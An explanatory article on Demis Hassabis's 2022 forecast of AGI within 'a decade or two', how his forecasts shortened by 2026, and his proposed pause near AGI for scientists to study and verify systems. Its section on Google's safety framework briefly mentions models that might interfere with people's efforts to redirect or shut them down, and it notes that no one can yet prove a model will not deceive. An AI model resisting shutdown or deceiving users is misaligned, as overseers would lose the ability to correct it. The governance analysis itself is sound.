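# Demis Hassabis's 2022 forecast of AGI and his proposal to slow down near it

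## What Hassabis said in the March 2022 interview

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, a London company that set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In March 2022, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast that he would not be very surprised if AGI came "in the next decade or two". Ten minutes later, he said that shortly before AGI arrived, it might be best to stop making the systems more powerful for a time so that the world's best scientists could study them. Both remarks were brief and hedged, so their exact wording matters.

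### Hassabis, DeepMind and the podcast

Hassabis came to AI from chess, game design and neuroscience, and Fry had asked him about this background in an interview for DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019). He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Xiao Liangshan, who works at a Chinese AI lab, writes in 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026) that the company named AGI as its goal from the start, when hardly anyone in industry worked on AI, and that the investor Peter Thiel got close to half of the shares for $2.3 million. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and ran it as a separate company inside Alphabet, Google's parent, as Patel explains in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. DeepMind was still a separate company within Alphabet in March 2022, with Hassabis as chief executive.

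Hassabis stayed chief executive when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab and become Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, the posts he holds now.

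The interview appeared on DeepMind's own podcast, and the credits to the episode, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (DeepMind, 2022), end with "Commissioned by DeepMind". Fry, the interviewer, was a professor at University College London and a regular BBC presenter who had made a first season with the company in 2019. The season's trailer, released on 10 January (DeepMind, 2022), promised listeners access to "the brilliant people building the technology of the future". A company's own podcast is not a place to expect cross-examination, but Fry did ask Hassabis what worried him and whether DeepMind ought to stop, and the company chose to publish his answers.

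Hassabis may have given the interview released on 15 March some time earlier, perhaps in 2021. In the January trailer, the makers described a season "recorded over six months" and included him among the people they had already interviewed. However, he also appeared in the season's first episode, and the trailer may refer to that conversation.

### AI and AGI in early 2022

At the time, DeepMind was known for its work on games and biology. Its program AlphaGo was the first to beat a professional at the board game Go, and a successor, AlphaZero, learned the game by playing against itself. In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked on that problem for fifty years (Isomorphic Labs, *A breakthrough unfolds*, 2022). Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work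 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, already existed, but the general public was not yet familiar with them. DeepMind had built one called Gopher, and the reading list for the season's second episode, *Speaking of intelligence*, includes the company's post on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the Hassabis episode. According to 虎嗅网, Hassabis had until then thought little of language models compared with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. The rest of the season suggests what counted as news at the time. It covered robots, including why some robotics demonstrations "are faking it", in the words of DeepMind's podcast page, as well as short-range weather forecasts, nuclear fusion and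 football tactics.

People at the company disagreed about how to reach AGI. In the fifth episode, a month before the Hassabis interview, the researcher David Silver argued that reinforcement learning alone might be enough, while Raia Hadsell, the director of robotics, doubted that anyone could design a single reward rich enough to drive all the learning. In the same episode, Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier the field had treated AGI as "lunatic fringe", and that colleagues would roll their eyes and walk off. He put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50.

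Hassabis now defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The published excerpts from the 2022 episode contain no such one-line definition. There, he gave Fry a list of signs that AGI was getting close. Four months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, he described something closer to a test, in which the system would be tried on thousands of tasks to see whether it reached human level across them. The signs and the test are broadly compatible, but the signs he named to Fry were achievements like producing a new scientific theory, and a system could pass a great many everyday tasks without doing that.

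### The episode in order

DeepMind released the interview on 15 March 2022 as the ninth and last episode of the season. A user of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, transcribed the main passages on AGI and published them with timestamps in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (WilliamKiely, 2022).

The first passage begins a little after six minutes. Hassabis expected progress towards AGI to be "more incremental" until the systems crossed a threshold. Before that threshold, he imagined a "middle zone" in which things would start "feeling interesting and strange". He said that AI had not reached this zone. None of the systems that DeepMind had built or worked with gave him any feeling of sentience or awareness; they were "just kind of programs that execute, albeit they learn". He would look out for a truly original idea, a new theory in science that "ends up holding",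 or perhaps a problem that the system had come up with and wanted to solve. Scientists can check whether a theory holds, but the feeling that a system is strange is an impression, and Hassabis did not say which would be decisive.

Fry asked him when, "if you're a betting man", that day would come. He said he thought AGI was "coming relatively soon", started to name a period, broke off to say "I wouldn't be super surprised", and finished with "in the next decade or two". Counted from the broadcast, that means 2032 to 2042. He gave no odds. On its own, "I wouldn't be super surprised" commits him to rather little, since a person can be unsurprised by something they didn't positively expect. He committed himself further with "relatively soon", which he qualified only with "I think". Legg's 50-50 estimate in the earlier episode is firmer, because one can at least say what it would mean for it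 to be wrong.

The next transcribed passage starts more than five minutes later. A commenter under the LessWrong post, who had evidently heard the whole episode, adds that Hassabis said it would be best to avoid making sentient AI, at least at first, because of the ethical problems it would raise.

Thirteen minutes into the interview, Fry asked whether one could, or should, give an AI a moral compass. Hassabis was not sure about the phrase, but he said the system was "definitely" going to need a value system. He reasoned that setting a machine a goal gives it an incentive. As the machine becomes more general, the goal affects more of what it does, until its incentives amount to a set of values whether or not anyone intended them to. Somebody then has to decide which actions to disallow and how the system should weigh side effects against its main aim. If the top-level aim is to keep humans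 happy, somebody also has to decide which humans, and what happiness is. He said the engineers would need philosophers, sociologists and psychologists for that, and pointed out that people have trouble working out their collective goals even among themselves.

Hassabis was more careful here than Silver had been on the same podcast. He treated the choice of goals as a problem that people had to solve and had not yet solved. Silver suggested that almost any reward might work if the environment were complex enough, and that it would be fine for future AIs to pursue many different ends, such as steering satellites or playing chess. WilliamKiely found that worrying because it sounded as if Silver was not thinking at all about AI whose goals conflict with ours.

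Fry then asked about the best possible outcome. Hassabis spoke of cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's, help with the climate, and a new renewable source of energy. He said these first gains would be followed by what "sometimes people describe" as "radical abundance". He called this the outcome he had always dreamed of. When Fry turned to what kept him awake at night, he began by defending that outcome as "a very plausible end state" and one of his reasons for working on AI.

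Hassabis then said that one of his biggest worries was how people would use AI "on the way to AGI". Like most technologies, he said, it could be used for good or bad, and the choice lay with society and governments. This worry was about people misusing AI in the years before AGI. He did not mention here the danger that a system might do things its makers had not foreseen, but he implied it about a minute later when he discussed a pause, since there would be little reason to stop and find out a system's limits if they were already known.

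On whether society was ready for AGI, Hassabis said, "I don't think, yet." He presented the podcast as part of preparing it. He said the public had to understand what was coming before society as a whole, "and not just the technologists", could work out what it wanted to do with these systems.

### The answer about a pause

At 17:07 Fry brought up two of Hassabis's earlier answers, "this sort of 20-year prediction" and the state of public understanding, and asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". Anyone who cites a 20-year prediction from this episode is quoting Fry. Hassabis had said a decade or two, and he did not correct her when she used the upper end of that range.

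Hassabis began his answer with "Potentially". He said he had always imagined that as AI approached "the sort of gray zone", the best course "might be to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". He credited the phrase "gray zone" to Fry and apparently meant by it the same period as his own "middle zone". The purpose of the pause would be to analyse the systems "down to minute detail" and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about them, so that their builders would know what the systems could and could not do.

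In the rest of his answer, Hassabis discussed who should do the work. At that stage, he said, "all the world's greatest minds should probably be thinking about this problem". He gave the example of Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, and said he had already raised the matter with him. He argued that Tao might be busy with the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but that this problem was "more pressing". He described the idea as "'Avengers assembled' of the scientific world", after the Marvel superhero team, and called it "a bit of like my dream".

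Hassabis qualified nearly every clause, but he was probably doing more than thinking aloud. He said he had "always" imagined such a pause, spoke of what he "would be advocating", and had discussed it with at least one of the people he wanted to involve. He was vaguer about DeepMind's responsibility, which was what Fry had asked about. He described what would be best, but did not say that DeepMind would stop or mention any other company that might have to stop with it.

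### Whether he mentioned CERN

In WilliamKiely's excerpts from the March 2022 interview, Hassabis's "Avengers" are gifted individuals. He does not say who would employ them, which governments would pay, or where they would meet, and he proposes no international body. He also does not mention CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. Writers often attribute a comparison with CERN to this interview, but he made it in later ones.

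WilliamKiely marks cuts with an ellipsis in brackets, and there is none between "Potentially" and "my dream", so it is very unlikely that the excerpt omits a comparison with CERN from the middle of Hassabis's answer about a pause. DeepMind's show notes, which link to an article on the Riemann hypothesis, don't mention CERN either. But the YouTube recording lasts 30 minutes and 29 seconds, and judging by the time stamps, the excerpts cover about five of those minutes and stop before the nineteenth. They leave out, among other things, a story about a meeting with the physicist Stephen Hawking on the future of AI. WilliamKiely was collecting remarks on AGI and had good reason to keep a proposal for an international laboratory, but Hassabis could still have mentioned one in the other 25 minutes.

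## His forecast of AGI within a decade or two, and how it has moved

The "decade or two" that Hassabis gave in March 2022 ends between 2032 and 2042. In October 2026, he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. The end of this newer range is more than two years before the start of the first. Part of the drop in the number of years is due to time passing. The rest is a change of view, though his forecasts did not shorten steadily.

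### What kind of forecast it was

Hassabis's phrase "in the next decade or two" could set a limit, meaning that AGI would probably exist by 2042. An arrival in 2027 would then fit his forecast. The phrase could also describe a window, meaning that AGI was ten to twenty years off and unlikely to come much sooner. His other phrase, "relatively soon", fits a limit slightly better, but it doesn't settle the matter.

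Hassabis gave no probability on either reading, whereas Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030. In WilliamKiely's excerpts, Legg adds that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take "three decades or so". That extends the other half of his probability to the early 2050s. If Hassabis meant a window, he was the more cautious of the two founders, because his window opened after Legg's 50% date.

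People can score Legg's forecast because it states a probability, which Hassabis's answer does not. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, so he will get 0.25 whatever happens, and a single outcome cannot prove him wrong. Someone who gave it a 5% chance would get about 0.90 if AGI came by then, much worse than Legg's score, and almost zero if it did not, which is somewhat better.

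### His forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal festival that he saw no reason for progress to slow down. He said AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade", according to the Fox Business article *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here*. He was vaguer in February 2024 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Demis Hassabis - Scaling, Superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, Rogue Nations Threat*. The interviewer brought up Legg's median of 2028, and Hassabis said only that AGI-like systems within a decade would not surprise him. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he more or less dodged the question but implied that 2030 was on track.

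Hassabis first gave a narrow range in January 2025, in Kantrowitz's (2025) interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. Three months later he gave a longer one to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, adding that an earlier date would not surprise him and that his view was "like a probability distribution". In Wired's *The Big Interview* (2025), he gave the longer range a probability of "maybe 50%". He still held that view of the range in early 2026, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

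Then the range narrowed again. Hassabis spoke to Harry Stebbings, an investor and podcaster, in April 2026 (transcribed by Versolexis), and gave a talk at Stanford in May. McDowell's (2026) automatic transcript of the talk has him predicting AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year". He must have said 2030, since he told Axios at about the same time that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported the Stanford remark as "three to five years", plus or minus a year, which is a different forecast.

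The October figure comes from the Journal's profile of Hassabis. He said there, "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

| Date | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | "in the next decade or two" | 2032–2042, or by 2042 | WilliamKiely |
| May 2023 | a few years, "maybe within a decade" | by 2033 | Fox Business |
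| February 2024 | no surprise "within the next decade" | by 2034 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2025 | "maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| 2025 | maybe 50% in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Wired |
| Early 2026 | five to ten years at the earliest | 2031–2036 or later | heise online, on an interview |
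| Early 2026 | three to five years | 2029–2031 | Kanchwala, on the Journal's profile |
| April 2026 | "a very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028–late 2029 | Kanchwala, on the Journal's profile |

The two entries for early 2026 conflict. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report longer timelines from Davos and from an AI summit in India that February, and calls the trajectory disputed. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a simpler account, in which Hassabis kept to five to ten years for a long time, then shortened his forecast to three to five at the start of 2026 and later to two to three. This account omits his January 2025 forecast, which was already three to five years.

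### How much of the change is real

The Journal's profile came four years and seven months after the podcast. If Hassabis had kept to his original dates, he would have told the Journal that AGI was roughly 5.5 to 15.5 years away.

The near end of his range fell from ten years to two. About 4.6 years of that eight-year drop came from time passing, and about 3.4 from a change in his view. The far end fell from twenty years to three. After subtracting the same 4.6 years, about 12.4 years of that drop came from a change in his view, so he has mainly given up the slow scenarios. If he meant his 2022 forecast only as an upper limit, only the far end can be compared, and his view moved by the full 12.4 years.

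The change since May 2026 doesn't need that correction, because he named calendar years in May. The middle of his window moved from 2030 to about the spring of 2029 in five months. But a one-year shift is not large for him. Between January and April 2025, his window moved later by two years at one end and five at the other, and he mentioned no setback. He may well have been describing different parts of one broad distribution to different interviewers. His remark about "updating" is better evidence that his forecast really changed in 2026 than the dates are.

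He gave some reasons in May. He told Axios he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. At Stanford he said several things had come together sooner than he expected. He also said that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the network design behind today's language models, had learned language from the internet without acting in the world.

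Hassabis also has a reason to mention the early end of a range, because he thinks society is unprepared for AGI and wants people to hurry. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "foothills of the singularity", at Google's developer conference to make governments and economists take AGI seriously. There is no sign that he gave an earlier date than he believed for the same purpose.

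### The 20-year plan

Hassabis often says that DeepMind began in 2010 as a 20-year project and is on schedule, which would put AGI in 2030. He said so when he returned to the company's podcast (*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*), and he told Wired that the company was "pretty much dead on track". He told Stebbings that he and Legg had arrived at about 20 years by extrapolating the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms. He answered "Not really" when Stebbings asked whether AGI was now closer than he had thought.

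The 2022 answer fits this story only if he meant "a decade or two" as an upper limit. If he meant that AGI would arrive between 2032 and 2042, he thought the project was running at least two years late. Two years is a small difference for an estimate given in decades, and he may have recorded the interview in 2021. The 2042 date is harder to explain, since someone who believes a plan will finish in 2030 has little reason to mention it.

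Legg's old blog posts, which Hassabis invites people to check, support him fairly well. At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2025 and its mean was 2028, so its 50-50 point lies between them, 15 to 18 years after DeepMind's founding. "Around 20" is therefore a slightly generous rounding. The founders were less sure in private. At Stanford, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's first game-playing system went for months without winning a point at Pong, and that he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early.

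"On track" compares one forecast with another, since nobody can say how far along a project is when its last steps are unknown. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Journal profile. In April 2026 his date had not really changed, but by October he was moving it "nearer and nearer". Both can be true if he changed his mind that summer, in which case he now expects DeepMind to reach its goal a little ahead of schedule.

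### How his definition affects the date

Hassabis measures AGI against the human brain because, as he told Stebbings, it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that his definition had never changed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He has used nearly the same words since at least January 2025, but his tests for AGI have varied. In March 2022 the test was original ideas, in July 2022 it was thousands of tasks, and by 2025 it was original ideas again.

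A less demanding definition of AGI would give an earlier date. Legg has since split AGI into levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A "minimal" AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and Legg gives it a 50% chance by 2028. "Full" AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, around the start of the range Hassabis gave in 2022. Hassabis's definition matches Legg's full AGI, yet he now expects it by late 2029, although Legg had seemed the bolder of the two in 2022.

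Hassabis has also said what today's systems lack. In January 2025 his list for Kantrowitz included reasoning, planning at several levels, long-term memory and the invention of new hypotheses. Reasoning was no longer among the gaps he listed for Stebbings in April 2026, which were these:

- **Continual learning.** A model learns little once its makers have finished training it. The brain seems to replay the day's memories during sleep and work them into what it already knows, and Hassabis thinks AI may need something similar. For now, developers put everything the model needs into its context window, the text it can take in at once, which he calls "a bit brute force".
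- **Long-term planning.** People can plan years ahead, and the systems are poor at it.
- **Consistency.** He calls current models "jagged intelligences", because they can do something impressive and then fail at something elementary when the question is put a little differently.

He told Stebbings that there might be a 50-50 chance that AGI needs further breakthroughs on top of today's large models. He also gave AGI a very good chance within five years, so he must expect any missing breakthroughs fairly soon. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* criticizes a similar tension in the January 2025 interview, in which he called systems "pretty far away" from inventing theories and then, almost immediately, gave AGI three to five years. The post adds that many such predictions have come and gone. This is a fair reason for doubt, but "pretty far" may mean only a few years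 in a field that moves this fast.

His Einstein test is meant to show whether a system can invent. In the version that 程 reports, a lab would give an AI only what people knew before 1901 and see whether it could reach Einstein's results of 1905 without hints: special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Kanchwala describes another version, in which the cutoff is 1911 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. That system would already have special relativity and Einstein's first work on gravity to build on, but it would have to find a single, very difficult theory. Hassabis told Perrigo that the system should come up with a worthy conjecture itself, so AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures posed by other people do not meet his standard in either version.

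In May 2026 he said that current systems "clearly can't" pass, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. The test is also hard to run because existing models have read about Einstein. A lab would have to train a new one only on old texts and keep out every trace of later physics. There is far less text from before 1901 than labs normally use, so a failure might only show that the model had too little to learn from. A pass would be very impressive, but a failure would be less informative, since almost every human would fail too.

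### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He repeated the claim in an interview with the investment firm a16z (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代*).

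Brockman's remarks at the briefing were more guarded than the slogan. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it is "not unreasonable to feel" that its era has begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Specialists in Australia also disputed OpenAI's claim, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

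Hassabis evidently does not accept it, since he was still putting AGI two to three years away seven weeks after the launch. He had already objected to loose definitions in 2025. When Perrigo reminded him that OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, he said there had been "a lot of watering down", and gave fundraising as one possible motive. He also has a commercial interest, because under a strict definition a competitor can't claim to have reached AGI first. But he was using his definition well before Astra came out.

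### The 2022 forecast in December 2026

Less than half of the first decade has passed, so it is too early to judge the forecast by elapsed time alone. If Hassabis meant a window, the forecast fails if AGI comes before March 2032, and he now expects it to come before then. If his October forecast is right, his 2022 window began at least two years and five months too late. If Brockman's claim is right, the window has already proved wrong.

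If he meant two decades as a limit, his forecast will be wrong only if AGI has not arrived by March 2042. But if systems in the mid-2030s still could not learn after training or give consistent answers, AGI by 2042 would look much less likely than it does today. If he meant only what he literally said, that he "wouldn't be super surprised", no outcome can refute him.

His October 2026 forecast is much easier to check. If no system has all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind by the end of October 2029, he will have been wrong. Companies already disagree about whether AGI exists, so people will need to agree on a test before then. The test he prefers requires training a model on data that doesn't mention Einstein.

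## How the pause near AGI was meant to work, and what happened instead

The pause that Hassabis described in 2022 required someone to notice that AI had entered the gray zone. The labs then had to stop raising performance while the world's best scientists worked out what the systems could do, by proof if possible. By December 2026, AI had shown at least one of the signs that Hassabis said he would look for, but Google was still making its models stronger, and nobody knew how to prove the most important things about them.

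### Whether AI has reached the gray zone

The signs Hassabis gave Fry were a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, and perhaps a system that chooses its own problem. He did not say how many of these had to appear before a pause, or who would judge.

The best candidate for an original idea is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Hassabis had hoped to draw Terence Tao away from. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems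 partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account, in which he divides the credit between himself and Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler "toy setting", and he found the right setting to try them on the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to make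 mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and other mathematicians are still working through the proof. Williams thinks it is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. But an idea can be original before many people understand it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the result to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in 2016. That seems about right, because in both cases people set the task and the machine found something they had not expected. The first sign has probably appeared, at least in mathematics.

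Google DeepMind followed within two weeks with a result in number theory. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average. For any odd prime ℓ, the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields should contain, on average, exactly 2 elements that give the identity when raised to the power ℓ. Mathematicians had proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971 but then made no further progress. DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of its Gemini 4 model, have proved it for ℓ = 5, with Carlo Pagano as the only human collaborator, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

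Nor are these two isolated successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, as Williams reports.

No AI system has yet produced a new scientific theory that has held up. A theorem doesn't qualify, because a theory about nature must also agree with observation. The closest is an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford and OpenAI developed with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation and the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, as any serious theory of quantum gravity should. VentureBeat notes that other physicists contest the proposal, and it would still need to predict something new that turned out to be true.

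Whether a system has chosen its own problem is arguable. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that on 25 November Google uploaded six papers its agents had written without any mathematician's help, but that the agents had started from problem statements. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a better example of a system choosing its own problem. In the summer a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but unexpectedly made progress on a related question, the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Mathematicians often turn to related questions when they are stuck. Still, Claude had started from a problem somebody else chose, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a system *wants* to solve anything.

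The "breakthrough conjecture" that Hassabis later demanded in an interview published by CMSWire is a standard for AGI itself. The 2022 signs were supposed to appear earlier, so a lab that waited for AI to meet the higher standard would have missed the gray zone.

### Whether the signs came early enough

One reader of WilliamKiely's post asked how sure Hassabis was that the signs would come before AGI, or long enough before it for a pause to help. If the Riemann proof was the first sign and his latest forecast is right, the world has had two to three years' warning. Scientists could do a lot in that time if the labs stopped now, but nobody could have counted on that much warning. In July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus was still for a proof in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz, and Tao had recently guessed 2050. If people can be wrong by decades about when a sign will appear, they should not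 be confident about how long they will have afterwards.

Another reader worried that Hassabis expected a "clear fire alarm". The Riemann proof is about as close to one as anyone could expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Williams takes the warning seriously but points out that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. People can therefore agree that the proof is a warning and still disagree about whether the danger is real. A pause needs a rule that the labs have accepted beforehand, and Hassabis did not propose one to Fry.

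### The race after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's competitors had much more to lose by being cautious. Hassabis first responded by calling for more caution. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

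Two months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, used an open letter to ask every lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis is not known to have signed it. This is consistent with what he told Fry, since he wanted a pause close to AGI rather than immediately. In May 2023 he did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not include a call for a pause.

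The merger that created Google DeepMind came between the letter and the statement. The combined lab's main job was to build Gemini to compete with the models behind ChatGPT. Google released the first version in December 2023 and has now reached Gemini 4. A stronger internal version was used for the Cohen–Lenstra result. Hassabis ran the lab for most of that time, and its models kept getting stronger.

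A commenter under WilliamKiely's post doubted that Hassabis could have made Google pause. The commenter suspected that he was relying on a safety committee with control over DeepMind's intellectual property, and predicted that Google would ignore it once real money was at stake. According to a follow-up comment after the merger, there was no sign of the committee, and Hassabis's remarks about Gemini had taken on "a capabilities tone". The commenter admitted that some of this was guesswork, but the main point stands, because Hassabis answered to Sundar Pichai and could argue for a pause but not impose one on Google. He has even less direct control now that he no longer runs the lab from day to day.

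Readers also asked whether he meant a pause at DeepMind or everywhere. His answer to Fry fits either reading, but the events of November 2026 support the wider one. The Riemann proof came from Anthropic, and the gravity proposal from a researcher at OpenAI. On 23 November the two companies separately released proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about which algebraic formulas can be computed efficiently. AI would have reached this point without Google. If Google had stopped alone, it could have studied its own models more carefully, but its competitors would soon have had stronger ones. The pause had to include at least the leading labs to work as Hassabis intended, and his plans for coordinating them came later.

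### What Google's safety framework requires

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest thing it has to a trigger for a pause. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) describe the first version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google's researchers start from a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and work out the least ability a model would need to play a part in it, which they call a critical capability level. They regularly test their models with "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. Once a model sets off the warning, Google applies a plan to prevent theft of the model and limit misuse. The plan also takes into account the benefits people would lose.

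Google has since tightened the process. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version, under which Google reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a relevant level. A safety case is a detailed argument that the developers have reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also requires this review before large-scale use inside the company. The third version also covers models that might interfere with people's attempts to redirect them or shut them down. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels to notice less extreme risks sooner.

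These levels are better triggers than Hassabis's signs in one way, because it is much easier to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack than whether its ideas are original. But Google didn't promise in either announcement to stop training. A review can delay the launch, and sometimes the internal use, of a model Google has already built, while Hassabis wanted developers to stop building stronger models for a while. Google also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework's risk areas don't include mathematics, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis without reaching a critical capability level, unless the same skill also made it very good at something like AI research.

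### What can be proved about a neural network

People can already produce the kind of proof that Hassabis hoped for, but only for small networks. Suppose that a network takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and answers "yes" when its output *y* is positive. It computes

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The sensors read a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and each may be off by as much as 0.1. The true value of *a* is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, and that of *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. This means a − b is at least 0.4, and so is h₁, while a + b − 1 is at most 0.2, and so is h₂. The output is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes" for every pair of values in these ranges. Testing couldn't cover all of these pairs, because there are infinitely many.

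The example also shows why the method works poorly on large networks. The lowest value *y* actually takes is 0.4, but the proof gave a lower bound of only 0.2 because it combined the worst case for h₁ with the worst case for h₂, which never occur together. Such gaps add up over many layers until the guaranteed range is too wide to rule anything out. Exact methods avoid these gaps, but their computation can grow exponentially with network size.

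Stating what one wants to prove is even harder. "The output is positive" is a precise statement about numbers, but nobody knows how to translate "the model will not deceive its users" into a condition on a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The proof above also covers only a small square of inputs. A language model's inputs are texts, and no simple range of numbers contains all the ways a person might phrase a request.

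Ordinary software is easier to verify because programmers can often write down what it should do. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in order, and programmers can prove that it always does. Engineers could also prove that the software running a language model multiplies its matrices correctly. That proof would be useful, but they couldn't learn from it how the model behaves or whether it is dangerous, because the behaviour comes from the weights that the software multiplies.

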